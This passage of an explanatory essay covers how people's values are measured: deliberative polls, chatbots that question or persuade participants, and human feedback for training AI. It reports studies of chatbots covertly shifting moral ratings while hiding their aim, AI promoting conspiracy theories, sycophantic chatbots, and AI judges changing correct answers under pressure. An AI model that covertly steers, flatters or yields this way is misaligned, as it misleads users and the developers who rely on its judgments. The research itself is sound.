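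Both discussions end with the same four ratings, so in each the average is 5 and the spread is half what it was. In discussion 1, everyone moves halfway to the average, so their order stays the same. In discussion 2, Ana goes from strongest opponent to strongest supporter.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, tell the two apart with *Kendall's rank correlation*, written τ (tau). It compares every possible pair of people and asks whether the one with the higher rating before still has the higher rating after:

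τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Four people make six pairs. In discussion 1, all six keep their order, so τ = (6 − 0)/6 = 1. In discussion 2, Ana overtakes Ben, Carla and Dev, and Carla overtakes Dev. These four pairs change order, while Ben and Carla, and Ben and Dev, keep theirs, so τ = (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3.

Goyal and colleagues calculated τ for two online deliberative polls that Stanford ran with Meta. In 2022, 6,342 people from 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in virtual spaces. In 2023, 1,529 people discussed generative AI. Researchers randomly assigned people to deliberate or to join a control group that only answered the surveys. In 2022, τ was lower among those who deliberated than in the control group on 69 of the 71 questions (97%), so those who deliberated changed places more. In 2023, it was lower on 41 of 44 (93%).

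The consistency is impressive, but the differences are small. For a typical question, τ was 0.248 with deliberation and 0.296 without it in 2022, and 0.327 and 0.385 in 2023. Because of how Goyal and colleagues break ties, the share of pairs that swapped order is (1 − τ)/2, or about 38% with deliberation and 35% without it in 2022, and 34% and 31% in 2023. So most of the reshuffling would have happened if everyone had just filled in the survey twice without deliberating.

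Random answers also lower τ. If people were so tired after hours of discussion that they ticked boxes without looking, τ would fall to about zero and they would appear to have reconsidered more deeply than anyone. The control group accounts for ordinary wavering, but not for any tiredness or confusion the discussion caused. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a preserved order could reflect regression to the mean, while a changed order suggests real reconsideration. But regression to the mean preserves order only among averages, since the chance variation behind it also makes individuals swap places. A third survey would help, because if people's new order stayed the same, it was more than noise.

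Some participants probably formed new preferences, though these may have followed from values they already held. Among deliberators, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3% before the 2022 discussions to 3.3% afterward. In the control group, it fell from 9.4% to 7.6%. These answers don't count toward τ, because someone who gave no first rating has no starting place to compare with her later one.

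### What happens in the room

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion tends to make groups more extreme, which he calls the "law of group polarization". Imagine that the woman joins five other people who also lean toward telling dying patients everything. Each knows a different reason for candor and few reasons against it, so they all hear more arguments for their own side. They also compare themselves with each other, and nobody wants to look less principled than the rest. If the woman's rating rises from 6 to 7, the change may reflect little more than who was in her group.

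Deliberative polls are designed to prevent this. The briefing supplies arguments that nobody in the group would have thought of, random assignment mixes people who disagree, and private questionnaires let them differ from the group without anyone knowing. These precautions seem to work fairly well. The method's developers examined each small group's opinion on each issue in 21 deliberative polls. The group's average moved toward the nearer extreme in about 45% of cases and away from it in the rest, but members' opinions became somewhat more alike in about 60% of cases.

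Outside Fishkin's lab, Esterling, Fung and Lee (*When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, 2019) also found, in a large randomized experiment, that small-group discussion persuaded people rather than polarizing them. The evidence on discussion in general is less reassuring. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers, of which about half found more polarization after deliberation and half found less. How the organizers set up the discussion evidently matters a great deal.

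However, a group can influence its members without making them extreme. Goyal and colleagues also examined a 2021 deliberative poll with 617 participants, held in partnership with 38 American colleges. Each of its 116 small groups discussed several proposals. An AI model rated 6,232 of the participants' statements as opposing the proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). When a group's average statement was one point more supportive, the group's opinion typically moved 1.6 points further toward support on the 0–10 scale, even after the researchers controlled for the group's initial opinion. Among people who said nothing about the proposal, the figure was still 1.2 points.

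The relationship was stronger when speakers backed up their statements with examples and anecdotes, but saying something new made no detectable difference. The researchers see this as a sign that people respond to well-supported arguments. It could also mean that people respond to good stories, such as the one about the frightened old man.

This result is observational, so it doesn't prove that the discussion changed anyone's mind. Some people may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then said so in the discussion. But the result raises the possibility that participants' conclusions depended on which room they were in. Tufano's groups of students ended up with different prices for the same unpleasant drink, and rooms could similarly reach different conclusions about a wealth tax. Organizers already assign people to rooms at random, so they could report how much of the variation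 in final answers comes from the room. If people are discovering what they want, that share should be low.

### Who writes the briefing and who turns up

The woman's answer might also depend on what she read. An advisory committee can make sure both sides approve the arguments, but it still has to decide what the sides are. A briefing on dying patients might contrast patients' right to know with their right not to know. Both sides could call it fair, but it would still lead readers to think in terms of patients' rights and leave out what families need or what a doctor may say in good conscience.

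Fishkin and colleagues reply that people with opposing views checked the materials, participants chose their own questions, and groups could ask neutral fact-checkers further questions. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. These are good reasons to think that nobody was pushing an agenda, but weaker evidence against a slant that nobody noticed, since participants can't object that an argument is missing if they have never heard it.

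Even a neutral briefing requires choices about what to include. The organizers left out which party supported each proposal, which made people think about the merits. But many voters use a party's endorsement as a shortcut, and some would defend that as a sensible way to decide about trade agreements they won't read. Having two committees write separate briefings, and giving each to a random half of the sample, would be a better test than asking participants whether the briefing was balanced. If both halves changed their views in the same direction, the results would be much harder to attribute to how a briefing was written.

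Self-selection is a separate worry, because people are invited at random but can decline. In the Dallas sample, the share of people with no more than a high-school education was 11 percentage points lower among participants than in the control group. Participants were also less likely to be white or to own their homes. The before-and-after comparisons measure how the same people changed, so self-selection doesn't invalidate them, but it does make it less certain that the rest of the public would have changed in the same way.

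People who choose to spend a weekend discussing politics might be unusually open to persuasion, for example. Fishkin and colleagues looked for signs of this and found almost none. Before the event, participants and controls were about equally likely to think that people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons. They also did about equally well on five of seven general political knowledge questions. These similarities are reassuring, but the groups still differed in their willingness to spend a weekend in Dallas, and a questionnaire can't remove that difference.

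### Does reading or talking change people's minds?

Bringing 500 people to Dallas to deliberate would be unnecessary if reading alone were enough. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) followed a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue. The jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase, when they had a lot to absorb and think over by themselves, than during the formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer concluded that private reflection might be much more important than advocates of public discussion had assumed.

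Their evidence comes from one small jury with no control group, and the jurors received the information before they discussed the issue. If people change their minds when they first think seriously about an issue, whichever step comes first will appear to cause most of the change, and a jury that talked before it read might have produced the opposite result. Fishkin and colleagues point to deliberative polls in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

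In 2017, a group of political scientists compared the two more directly, with help from two US senators, Mike Crapo of Idaho and Thom Tillis of North Carolina. Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, randomly assigned the senators' constituents to one of three activities, all about immigration reform:

- In the discussion condition, 198 people went through background material and videos and then discussed the options by text chat, in groups of two to nine, for up to an hour.
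- In the reflection condition, 102 people worked through the same material and the same trade-offs alone, in a questionnaire that was hard to rush.
- In the control condition, 102 people had access to the same material but could skip it.

The researchers then asked 41 questions on topics such as satisfaction with the session, knowledge of immigration, emotions, and trust in government. On average, scores were 5.8 percentage points higher than the control group's after discussion and 3.3 points higher after private reflection, and the difference between the two was statistically significant. The gain on the factual quiz was larger after private reflection (7 points) than after discussion (4 points), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

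Discussion therefore seems to add something, but the study doesn't show that it brings people closer to what they want. Most of the 41 questions were about how people felt about the session, the issue or politics in general. The closest measure was people's own reports of whether they had learned something or changed their minds, which are unreliable. The discussion group also had to turn up at a set time, so less committed people were more likely to drop out. The researchers adjusted for differences they could measure, such as age and interest in politics.

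Even if discussion changes more minds than reading does, that doesn't necessarily make it better. Equality by Lot's *Citizens’ assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016), a post on a blog about choosing decision-makers by lottery, argues that people who talk to each other no longer judge independently, so one person's bad argument can mislead the whole group. It cites the mathematician Condorcet's proof that a majority is very likely to be right if each voter is more likely right than wrong and decides independently. The post mainly criticizes juries that have to reach a joint decision. Deliberative polls don't require one, but their members still spend the weekend listening to each other, so the same objection could apply.

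This also means that a deliberative poll contains less information than its size suggests. With groups of *m* people, and a share *r* of the variation in answers due to the group, the effective sample size is:

number of participants / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

The Dallas groups had about 13 members each. If group membership accounted for 5% of the variation, a figure invented for this example, the 523 participants would provide as much information as 523/(1 + 12 × 0.05), or about 327, people who had thought about the issues separately.

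Anyone who elicits values in groups can separate the effects of reading and discussion by asking people for their ratings three times: before the briefing, after they have read it and thought it over alone (perhaps with an AI asking the questions), and after the discussion. Suppose the woman goes from 6 to 4 after reading and from 4 to 2 after the discussion. The interviewer could then compare her group with others that read the same briefing. If people like her also moved from 4 to 2 in those groups, the discussion probably brought out something that reading hadn't. If they moved to 5 in some groups and 2 in others, her final rating reflects the group she was in at least as much as her own values.

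## When an AI does the questioning

A researcher who wants to ask thousands of people about dying patients needs many interviewers, and each will ask slightly different questions. A chatbot can question everyone in much the same way and record every word. It runs on a language model, an AI trained on huge amounts of text, so the researcher can change how it challenges people by rewriting its instructions. This makes it easy to measure how much the chatbot steers people's answers, since one set of instructions can have it argue for higher answers and another for lower ones. It also means that a few lines of text that respondents never see can affect what they say they value.

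### A chatbot that pushes moral ratings up or down

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave 53 young adults in Hong Kong eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance. Participants rated how immoral each was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated it again. Four of the conversations were about the scenario. In the other four, the control, a different chatbot made small talk about things like cats and dogs. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight scenarios once more.

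The chatbot that discussed the scenarios knew each participant's first rating. It tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5, and it picked a direction at random for a rating of 5. Under a similar rule, the woman who gave candor a 6 out of 7 would hear about the frightened old man. If she had given it a 2, she would have heard about the patient who would have spent her last months differently.

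Teng and colleagues instructed the AI to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position", ask people for their reasons, and never reveal which way it was pushing. To make people more lenient, it brought up, for example, the wrongdoer's motives and whether the harm could be undone. To make them stricter, it brought up foreseeable harm and the alternatives the wrongdoer had ignored. It presented all of this as questions and comparisons rather than open argument, so much of what it wrote could have come from a neutral interviewer.

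| Scenarios | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rated below 5, chatbot pushed up (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| First rated above 5, chatbot pushed down (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control, small talk only (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot pushed, and both shifts were still there two weeks later. Teng and colleagues conclude that short conversations can change people's moral values for at least that long, and that the effect grew. They also think participants were unaware of the influence, because participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since people can like a chatbot and still notice that it disagrees with them.

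### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

The chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction regression to the mean would have moved them anyway, so the table doesn't show how much of the change the chatbot caused. Yu and Chen's made-up group ratings of faces had the same flaw.

By a rough calculation, this could account for three-quarters of the fall after two weeks and about two-thirds of the rise. Participants' first ratings averaged about 6. If the correlation between ratings two weeks apart were 0.66, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for their dilemmas, ratings that began at 7.48 would fall to about 6.98 by themselves, and ratings that began at 3.19 would rise to about 4.15. The real correlation for these scenarios may be higher or lower.

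The control row in the table doesn't settle the question because it combines high and low ratings, and their average can stay almost the same while the high ones drift down and the low ones drift up.

The same flaw affects the "persuasion index" that Teng and colleagues used to combine both directions. For the scenarios people discussed, the index is the change in the direction the chatbot argued for, divided by the first rating. For the control scenarios, a rise always counts as positive and a fall as negative. Suppose the chatbot has no effect, but one rating drifts from 8 to 7 and another from 2 to 3. The index would be (1/8 + 1/2)/2, or 0.31, for discussed scenarios and (−1/8 + 1/2)/2, or 0.19, for control scenarios, so the chatbot would still look persuasive.

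Teng and colleagues knew about this problem and ran a better check, splitting the control scenarios into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below it. Average ratings in neither group changed significantly during the five minutes of small talk, while ratings of the discussed scenarios did change. The chatbot therefore probably had an immediate effect, but the evidence that it made people more lenient was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

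Their check on the two-week result is less convincing. Between the end of the conversation and the follow-up two weeks later, the high control ratings fell significantly, while the high ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two sets of ratings was shrinking. If it closed completely, the chatbot only produced in five minutes a change that would have happened within two weeks anyway. Comparing the total change from first rating to last in the two sets of high-rated scenarios would show whether it did, but Teng and colleagues do not report that comparison.

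Ratings of exactly 5 would be the cleanest evidence, because the direction was random for those ratings and regression should favor neither side. The results don't show them separately, and there may have been too few to analyze.

Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved. If they had come to see the manager's favoritism as less wrong, they should probably have wanted to punish him less. Punishment ratings shifted slightly in the chatbot's direction right after the conversations, but two weeks later the overall difference from the control was gone. Teng and colleagues reply that punishment is a separate judgment and that the chatbot was meant to change only how wrong people thought the behavior was. Still, this is a poor result on the check for agreement across methods.

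Even a perfect correction for regression would not show whether the chatbot's slant mattered. The control conversations were about pets, so people who talked about the manager spent five more minutes thinking about him than the control group did. They might have changed their ratings just as much after neutral questions about him.

### A chatbot that only asks

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), mostly from Google DeepMind, tested a chatbot designed to be neutral. Their analysis covered 1,173 Americans, who each read a short factual briefing on one policy: live facial recognition by the police, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. They rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7. For the next seven minutes, about a third,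 chosen at random, talked to the chatbot, while others wrote down their thoughts and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then rated the policy again, discussed it by text for ten minutes in a group of three, and rated it a final time.

Li and colleagues designed the chatbot to help people say what they thought and why, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. They told it not to argue for either side, praise or criticize anyone's position, or try to make anyone less extreme. It also had to keep its replies to two or three sentences and avoid raising one objection after another. People who wrote alone worked from a list of questions on the same topics.

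One participant supported the Medicaid requirement on the principle that people who receive help should contribute to society. When the chatbot asked how the requirement would work in practice, the participant admitted having no idea. Later the participant said that good health makes people prosperous. The chatbot pointed out that people may need to be healthy before they can work, and asked how that fit with the principle. The participant thought the problem seemed circular but kept a rating of 5, and lowered it to 4 only after the group discussion.

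Socrates questioned Polus in much the same way, by setting something Polus had said against his original claim. The chatbot's question was fair, since the participant had brought up health. But even a chatbot that takes no side has to choose which remark to follow up. If it had asked about the duty to contribute instead, the participant might have become more sure of the 5.

| | Chatbot | Writing alone | Unrelated video |
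|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Changed between for, neutral and against | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average size of change before the discussion | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average size of change from first rating to last | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Among people who watched the video, 17.4% changed their rating even though nobody had asked them to reconsider anything, which makes the video a useful baseline. After talking to the chatbot, 30.1% changed theirs, so the conversation accounts for about 13 percentage points. Writing alone added about 6 percentage points to the baseline.

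Writing alone also left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did, by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (complete agreement or disagreement). Li and colleagues suggest that people who reason alone mostly find support for what they already think, because nobody objects. The people who wrote also said they understood the policy less well than those who watched the video did. So, as in the failed replications of Fernbach's study, people who noticed gaps in their knowledge didn't become more moderate.

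This result is tentative. Li and colleagues made 18 comparisons at that stage without correcting for multiple testing, and this one barely reached significance and disappeared after the group discussion. The writers were also not significantly more extreme than the people who had used the chatbot. Still, the result is a reason not to treat private reflection as a neutral standard for judging other kinds of questioning.

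### Does equal change mean no steering?

Li and colleagues think their chatbot did not systematically steer people, because those who used it ended up no further from their first ratings than anyone else. The chatbot seems to have prompted changes that would otherwise have come later, during the group discussion. People who had watched the video changed their ratings by an average of 0.70 points during the discussion, compared with 0.55 for people who had used the chatbot. We would expect this if the chatbot raised the same considerations that other participants were about to raise.

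The average direction of the change was also similar, which is better evidence because the size of a change doesn't show its direction. Whether people had used the chatbot, watched the video or written, they ended up about a third of a point less favorable to facial recognition and to work requirements, and their views on public broadcasting hardly changed.

However, both comparisons use the final ratings, which people gave after talking to two others for ten minutes. That discussion changed the video group's ratings more than the chatbot had changed anyone's, so it could have hidden an earlier push from the chatbot. A researcher who uses a chatbot to find out what people value will usually stop when the conversation ends. That researcher needs to know which way people had moved by then, but Li and colleagues report only how far.

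All three members of each group had also prepared in the same way. If the chatbot tended to suggest the same consideration to everyone, they would have heard it again from each other in the discussion. During the discussion, the gap between a group's most extreme members shrank by 0.56 points in groups that had used the chatbot, 0.45 in groups that had written and 0.37 in groups that had watched the video. Li and colleagues think the chatbot may have prepared people to find common ground, but members would also find it easier to agree if they had all just heard the same idea.

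The chatbot knew each person's first rating, so it could have nudged supporters one way and opponents the other, and the effects would have cancelled out in the averages. There is little sign of that, since people's views were about as extreme after talking to it as after the video. Most participants also thought the chatbot was neutral, but they could have missed a slant.

Li and colleagues say that a carefully designed neutral AI could still influence opinion without anyone intending it. A stronger test would let a random half of the participants stop after the chatbot and ask them again a month later. It would also use several models and two more chatbots told to argue in opposite directions. If the neutral chatbot's users ended up with views close to those of one slanted chatbot's users, the neutral chatbot probably wasn't very neutral.

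### How far an AI can move people

A chatbot told to persuade can shift people's opinions substantially. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 and then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who argued for it. The AI raised agreement by about 13 points compared with a chat about something non-political. Champion debaters raised it by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and could earn large bonuses. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

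Because everyone argued for the proposal, those 13 points (U − C in the earlier notation) are the sum of steering and common shift. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), nearly 4,000 Americans across four experiments discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. Average belief moved substantially in whichever direction the AI argued. These were beliefs about facts, which an AI can misrepresent, and the AI became far less effective at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. That remedy will help less with moral questions, because the stories about the old man and the other patient could both be true and each would still be one-sided.

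People's confidence in their views may be easier to lower than to raise. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that when researchers told an AI to strengthen or weaken people's stated views, it lowered their confidence but never raised it, and the drop lasted up to three weeks. A researcher who only challenges people could wrongly conclude that they never held their views very firmly.

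Much of the AI's advantage over people comes from how much it writes. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Across the AI and human persuaders, those who made more checkable claims per conversation were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

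Li and colleagues' limit of two or three sentences is therefore a sensible precaution, but it isn't sufficient, because the slower AI still moved people by nearly 10 points. The model also matters. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models with 19,145 people and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Anyone who replaces the model behind a questioning chatbot should measure its steering again, even if the instructions stay the same.

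Most of the persuasion wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of their participants for new ratings five to ten months later, when the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be chance. In a separate experiment, the AI got people to give much more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. So changes in what people do right after a conversation can be as temporary as changes in what they say. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) also found that the effects of a single chatbot conversation did not last.

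### Hidden arguments and open ones

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether AI's persuasiveness in experiments extends to ordinary chatbot use. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of these also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

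Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people to sit through a political argument. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise argues that the persuasion found in experiments hasn't carried over to the real world. These arguments are less reassuring when a chatbot is used to elicit values. A person who agrees to spend ten minutes answering its questions about dying patients is in much the same position as the people who had the open conversation, because the topic is certain to come up and she has agreed to think about it.

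She may also put up less resistance than she would with a human interviewer. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's opinion. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many saw no point in arguing with something that couldn't change its mind.

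An interviewer therefore shouldn't read a lack of objections as agreement. Before the woman gives her second rating, the chatbot could ask whether anything is wrong with the case it just described. If she replies that most dying patients aren't like the old man, that objection should count as much as if she had raised it unprompted.

Openness about the chatbot's purpose also helps. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people were less persuaded when they knew a chatbot intended to persuade them. In one version, they saw its exact instructions before the conversation. The researchers had chosen issues on which AI had been especially persuasive. Anyone eliciting values could show the chatbot's instructions to a random half of the participants. If that half's answers change less, some of the change in the other half depended on not knowing what the chatbot was doing.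 This comparison is a version of the endorsement check that doesn't require people to admit afterward that a chatbot talked them into something.

### Who will put up with being questioned?

Many people would rather talk to an AI that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 Americans to describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three unlabeled chatbots, in random order. One agreed with and supported their views, one was neutral, and one questioned their views and offered counterarguments. When asked which chatbot they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed with them, compared with the one-third expected by chance.

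Whichever chatbot people preferred, they were about equally likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the flattering chatbot more often said it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging one more often said it was the most objective. The conversations were about personal problems, and people may want more sympathy when discussing those than when rating a statement about doctors.

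People who prefer flattery may still accept being questioned. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people had twelve conversations over three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot. About 84% finished all twelve, and dropout rates did not differ significantly between the three chatbots. But the researchers assigned the chatbots and paid people to take part, with a bonus for finishing. An app that lets people switch chatbots or leave at any time may lose many more of those who dislike being challenged.

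People leaving before they give a second rating would bias the results if they would have responded differently from those who stay. Suppose questioning lowers the ratings of 50 people by 10 points each and has no effect on another 50, so the average drop is 5 points. If 40 of the unaffected people get annoyed and leave before the second rating, the average drop among the remaining 60 is 500/60, or about 8.3 points. The chatbot would appear to have changed people more than it did. Random assignment doesn't prevent this if one chatbot annoys more people than another.

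A researcher can limit the damage by recording the first rating before the chatbot asks anything, reporting how many people leave each version of the conversation, and asking people for a final rating as they leave. Making the chatbot more agreeable to keep people from leaving would be a mistake. If the chatbot praises the woman's 6, she will probably give a 6 again, and the researcher could mistake the repeated answer for a settled view.

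Chatbots may drift toward praise even when nobody asks them to. Ibrahim and colleagues had to run their neutral chatbot's replies through the model a second time to remove validating language. To make the challenging chatbot argue, they gave it a hidden example of a user asking it to point out flaws. Instructions alone therefore don't prove that a chatbot questioned people as intended. Someone who doesn't know the instructions should read a sample of the transcripts and guess which way, if any, the chatbot leaned.

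## Collecting human feedback for AI by arguing with the people who give it

If an interviewer misjudges what the woman values, the mistake is about one person, but a developer who trains an AI model on her answer may pass the mistake on to everyone who uses the model. Developers mostly collect such answers by having people, called *annotators*, compare two replies and click on the better one. Annotators usually aren't questioned about their choices, and some researchers want to question them first so that models learn from more considered answers. Whether that would help depends on what is wrong with the current answers and how questioning would change them.

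### How clicks become a reward

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her father is dying and has asked not to hear how long he has left. She wants to know whether to tell him anyway. Reply A urges her to be honest with him, and reply B suggests that she respect his wish. RLHF turns people's opinions of such replies into training in three steps:

1. Annotators read both replies and choose one.
2. The developer trains a *reward model*, which gives every reply a score, so that the replies people chose score higher than the ones they rejected.
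3. The developer trains the chatbot to write replies that get high scores.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the two scores, then:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores 1.1 points higher, the probability is 75%. Training adjusts the scores until they make the recorded choices as likely as possible, so if 75 out of 100 annotators choose A, the gap settles near ln(75/25), or 1.1.

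The formula allows for mistakes, in which people choose the lower-scoring reply, but it treats every choice as a noisy reading of one fixed difference in quality. The 75% could mean that everyone mildly prefers A, or that half the annotators firmly believe in honesty and the rest have no opinion and choose at random. The reward model learns a gap of 1.1 either way. Developers could distinguish the two cases by asking the same people twice, but they rarely do.

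### What annotators' answers contain

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations may not reflect a preference at all. They searched two public datasets for people who had judged the same thing more than once. In one of them, PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical reply to an identical prompt at least 15 points differently on a 100-point scale, and sorted them by likely cause:

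- They classed 25 as non-attitudes. One annotator rated a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.
- They classed 14 as constructed preferences. A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got an 87 and a 54 from the same person, who may have found it balanced one time and evasive the other.
- They classed four as *measurement artifacts*, meaning that the rating reflected a problem with the task or with how the person did it. One chatbot had only repeated the prompt, and an annotator gave this a 47 and a 1.
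- The last case looked like a real preference that had not yet settled.

These proportions describe only ratings that had already changed a lot, so they don't mean that 57% of all annotations are noise. The sorting also relied on the researchers' judgment of what a person could reasonably care about. For example, someone who gave the greeting a 10 may have found it irritating that day.

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Some requests were rewordings of others, and 17% of the time an annotator's ratings of such a pair were more than 30 points apart. One person gave a 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and a 0 to a reworded version.

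The less consistent half of the annotators also rated requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of requests. Demographic, ideological and psychological measures explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't screen for it in advance.

It isn't clear that the new verdicts are better. An annotator who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 will rarely differ from herself by more than 10 points. Some annotators may therefore be consistent only because they are strict about everything, and removing people who waver would give the strict ones more influence. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model. They also point out that a consistency check can't show what annotators mean. One person may take "helpful"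 to mean informative and another comforting, and each may still rate consistently.

### When the record is wrong

A system that argues with annotators has to refer to their choices, so it matters whether they would notice if it got one wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this by adapting the choice blindness experiments to annotation. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. Four times, the next page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify the choice. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

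Only 21% of the explanations clearly drew on the swapped reply. Another 34.5% fit the reply the participant had chosen, so many people were explaining their own choice and either didn't notice or didn't mention that the screen showed the wrong reply. Another 9% objected, and the rest were too vague to classify.

Fifty people is a small sample, and they had no personal stake in the texts, which were unfamiliar replies to questions such as why Lucifer is called the morning star. They also couldn't see the two replies side by side when they gave their reasons. People would probably remember a choice about their own father better. In ordinary annotation nobody swaps anything and the dataset records what the person clicked, so the result doesn't mean that 91% of RLHF labels are wrong. But if a questioning chatbot misstates someone's choice, a developer can't count on that person to correct it.

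### Why accuracy hides the damage

Wu also measured how wrong labels affect reward models. He took a public dataset of 160,800 pairs, swapped the chosen and rejected replies in a random share of them, and trained models on the altered data. For a small model, the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected replies halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, while for a larger model this took about 33%. Developers usually check accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen reply scores higher, but accuracy barely changed. The table shows the results for the small model.

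| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Test pairs ranked differently from the model trained on unswapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

This follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, and someone swaps 30% of the labels at random. The recorded share for A is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%, and the score gap shrinks from ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39 to ln(62/38) ≈ 0.49. A still scores higher, so the accuracy test counts the pair as correct even though about two-thirds of the gap is gone.

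The rankings also changed, whereas shrinking every gap in proportion would do little harm. With 10% of labels swapped, the model ranked 11% of test pairs differently. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and about 5% went from wrong to right.

Errors on close calls did the most damage. When Wu swapped only the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the small model ranked 40% of test pairs differently, compared with 23% when he swapped the 30% with the largest gaps. People are probably also easiest to sway on close calls, so labels that a challenger has changed may do more harm than the same number of random errors.

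Wu tested accuracy against unaltered labels, which a developer who argues with every annotator doesn't have. If the questioning is slanted, the test pairs will have the same slant as the training pairs, and accuracy could even rise.

### Arguing with AI judges instead

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people as judges. The models are cheap to question, but Wu found that questioning them reveals little. He had fifteen models choose between replies and explain their choices. He then either calmly told the model that it had chosen the other reply, or described its choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider.

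Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false claim no more than 1.5% of the time, but they could look back at their own explanation in the conversation. When Wu let them give only a choice, with no explanation, one model, DeepSeek-R1, accepted 52% of the false claims, up from 1.5%.

When Wu pressed the models with an opinion but no argument, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. The median covers thirteen of the fifteen models because a coding error spoiled the comparison for the other two. So a developer who argues with judges like these will mostly hear his own opinion repeated. The fifteen included small and older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, and newer ones may change their choices less often. Anyone who plans to challenge an AI judge can check how easily it changes its choice by pushing it in both directions.

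### Systems that question people before recording an answer

Several research teams have built systems that question people and record their answers. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes an early one, moral graph elicitation. A chatbot asks people about meaningful choices they have made and what they paid attention to, then summarizes what they say on a "values card". Participants later judge whether someone who moved from living by one card to living by another would have become wiser.

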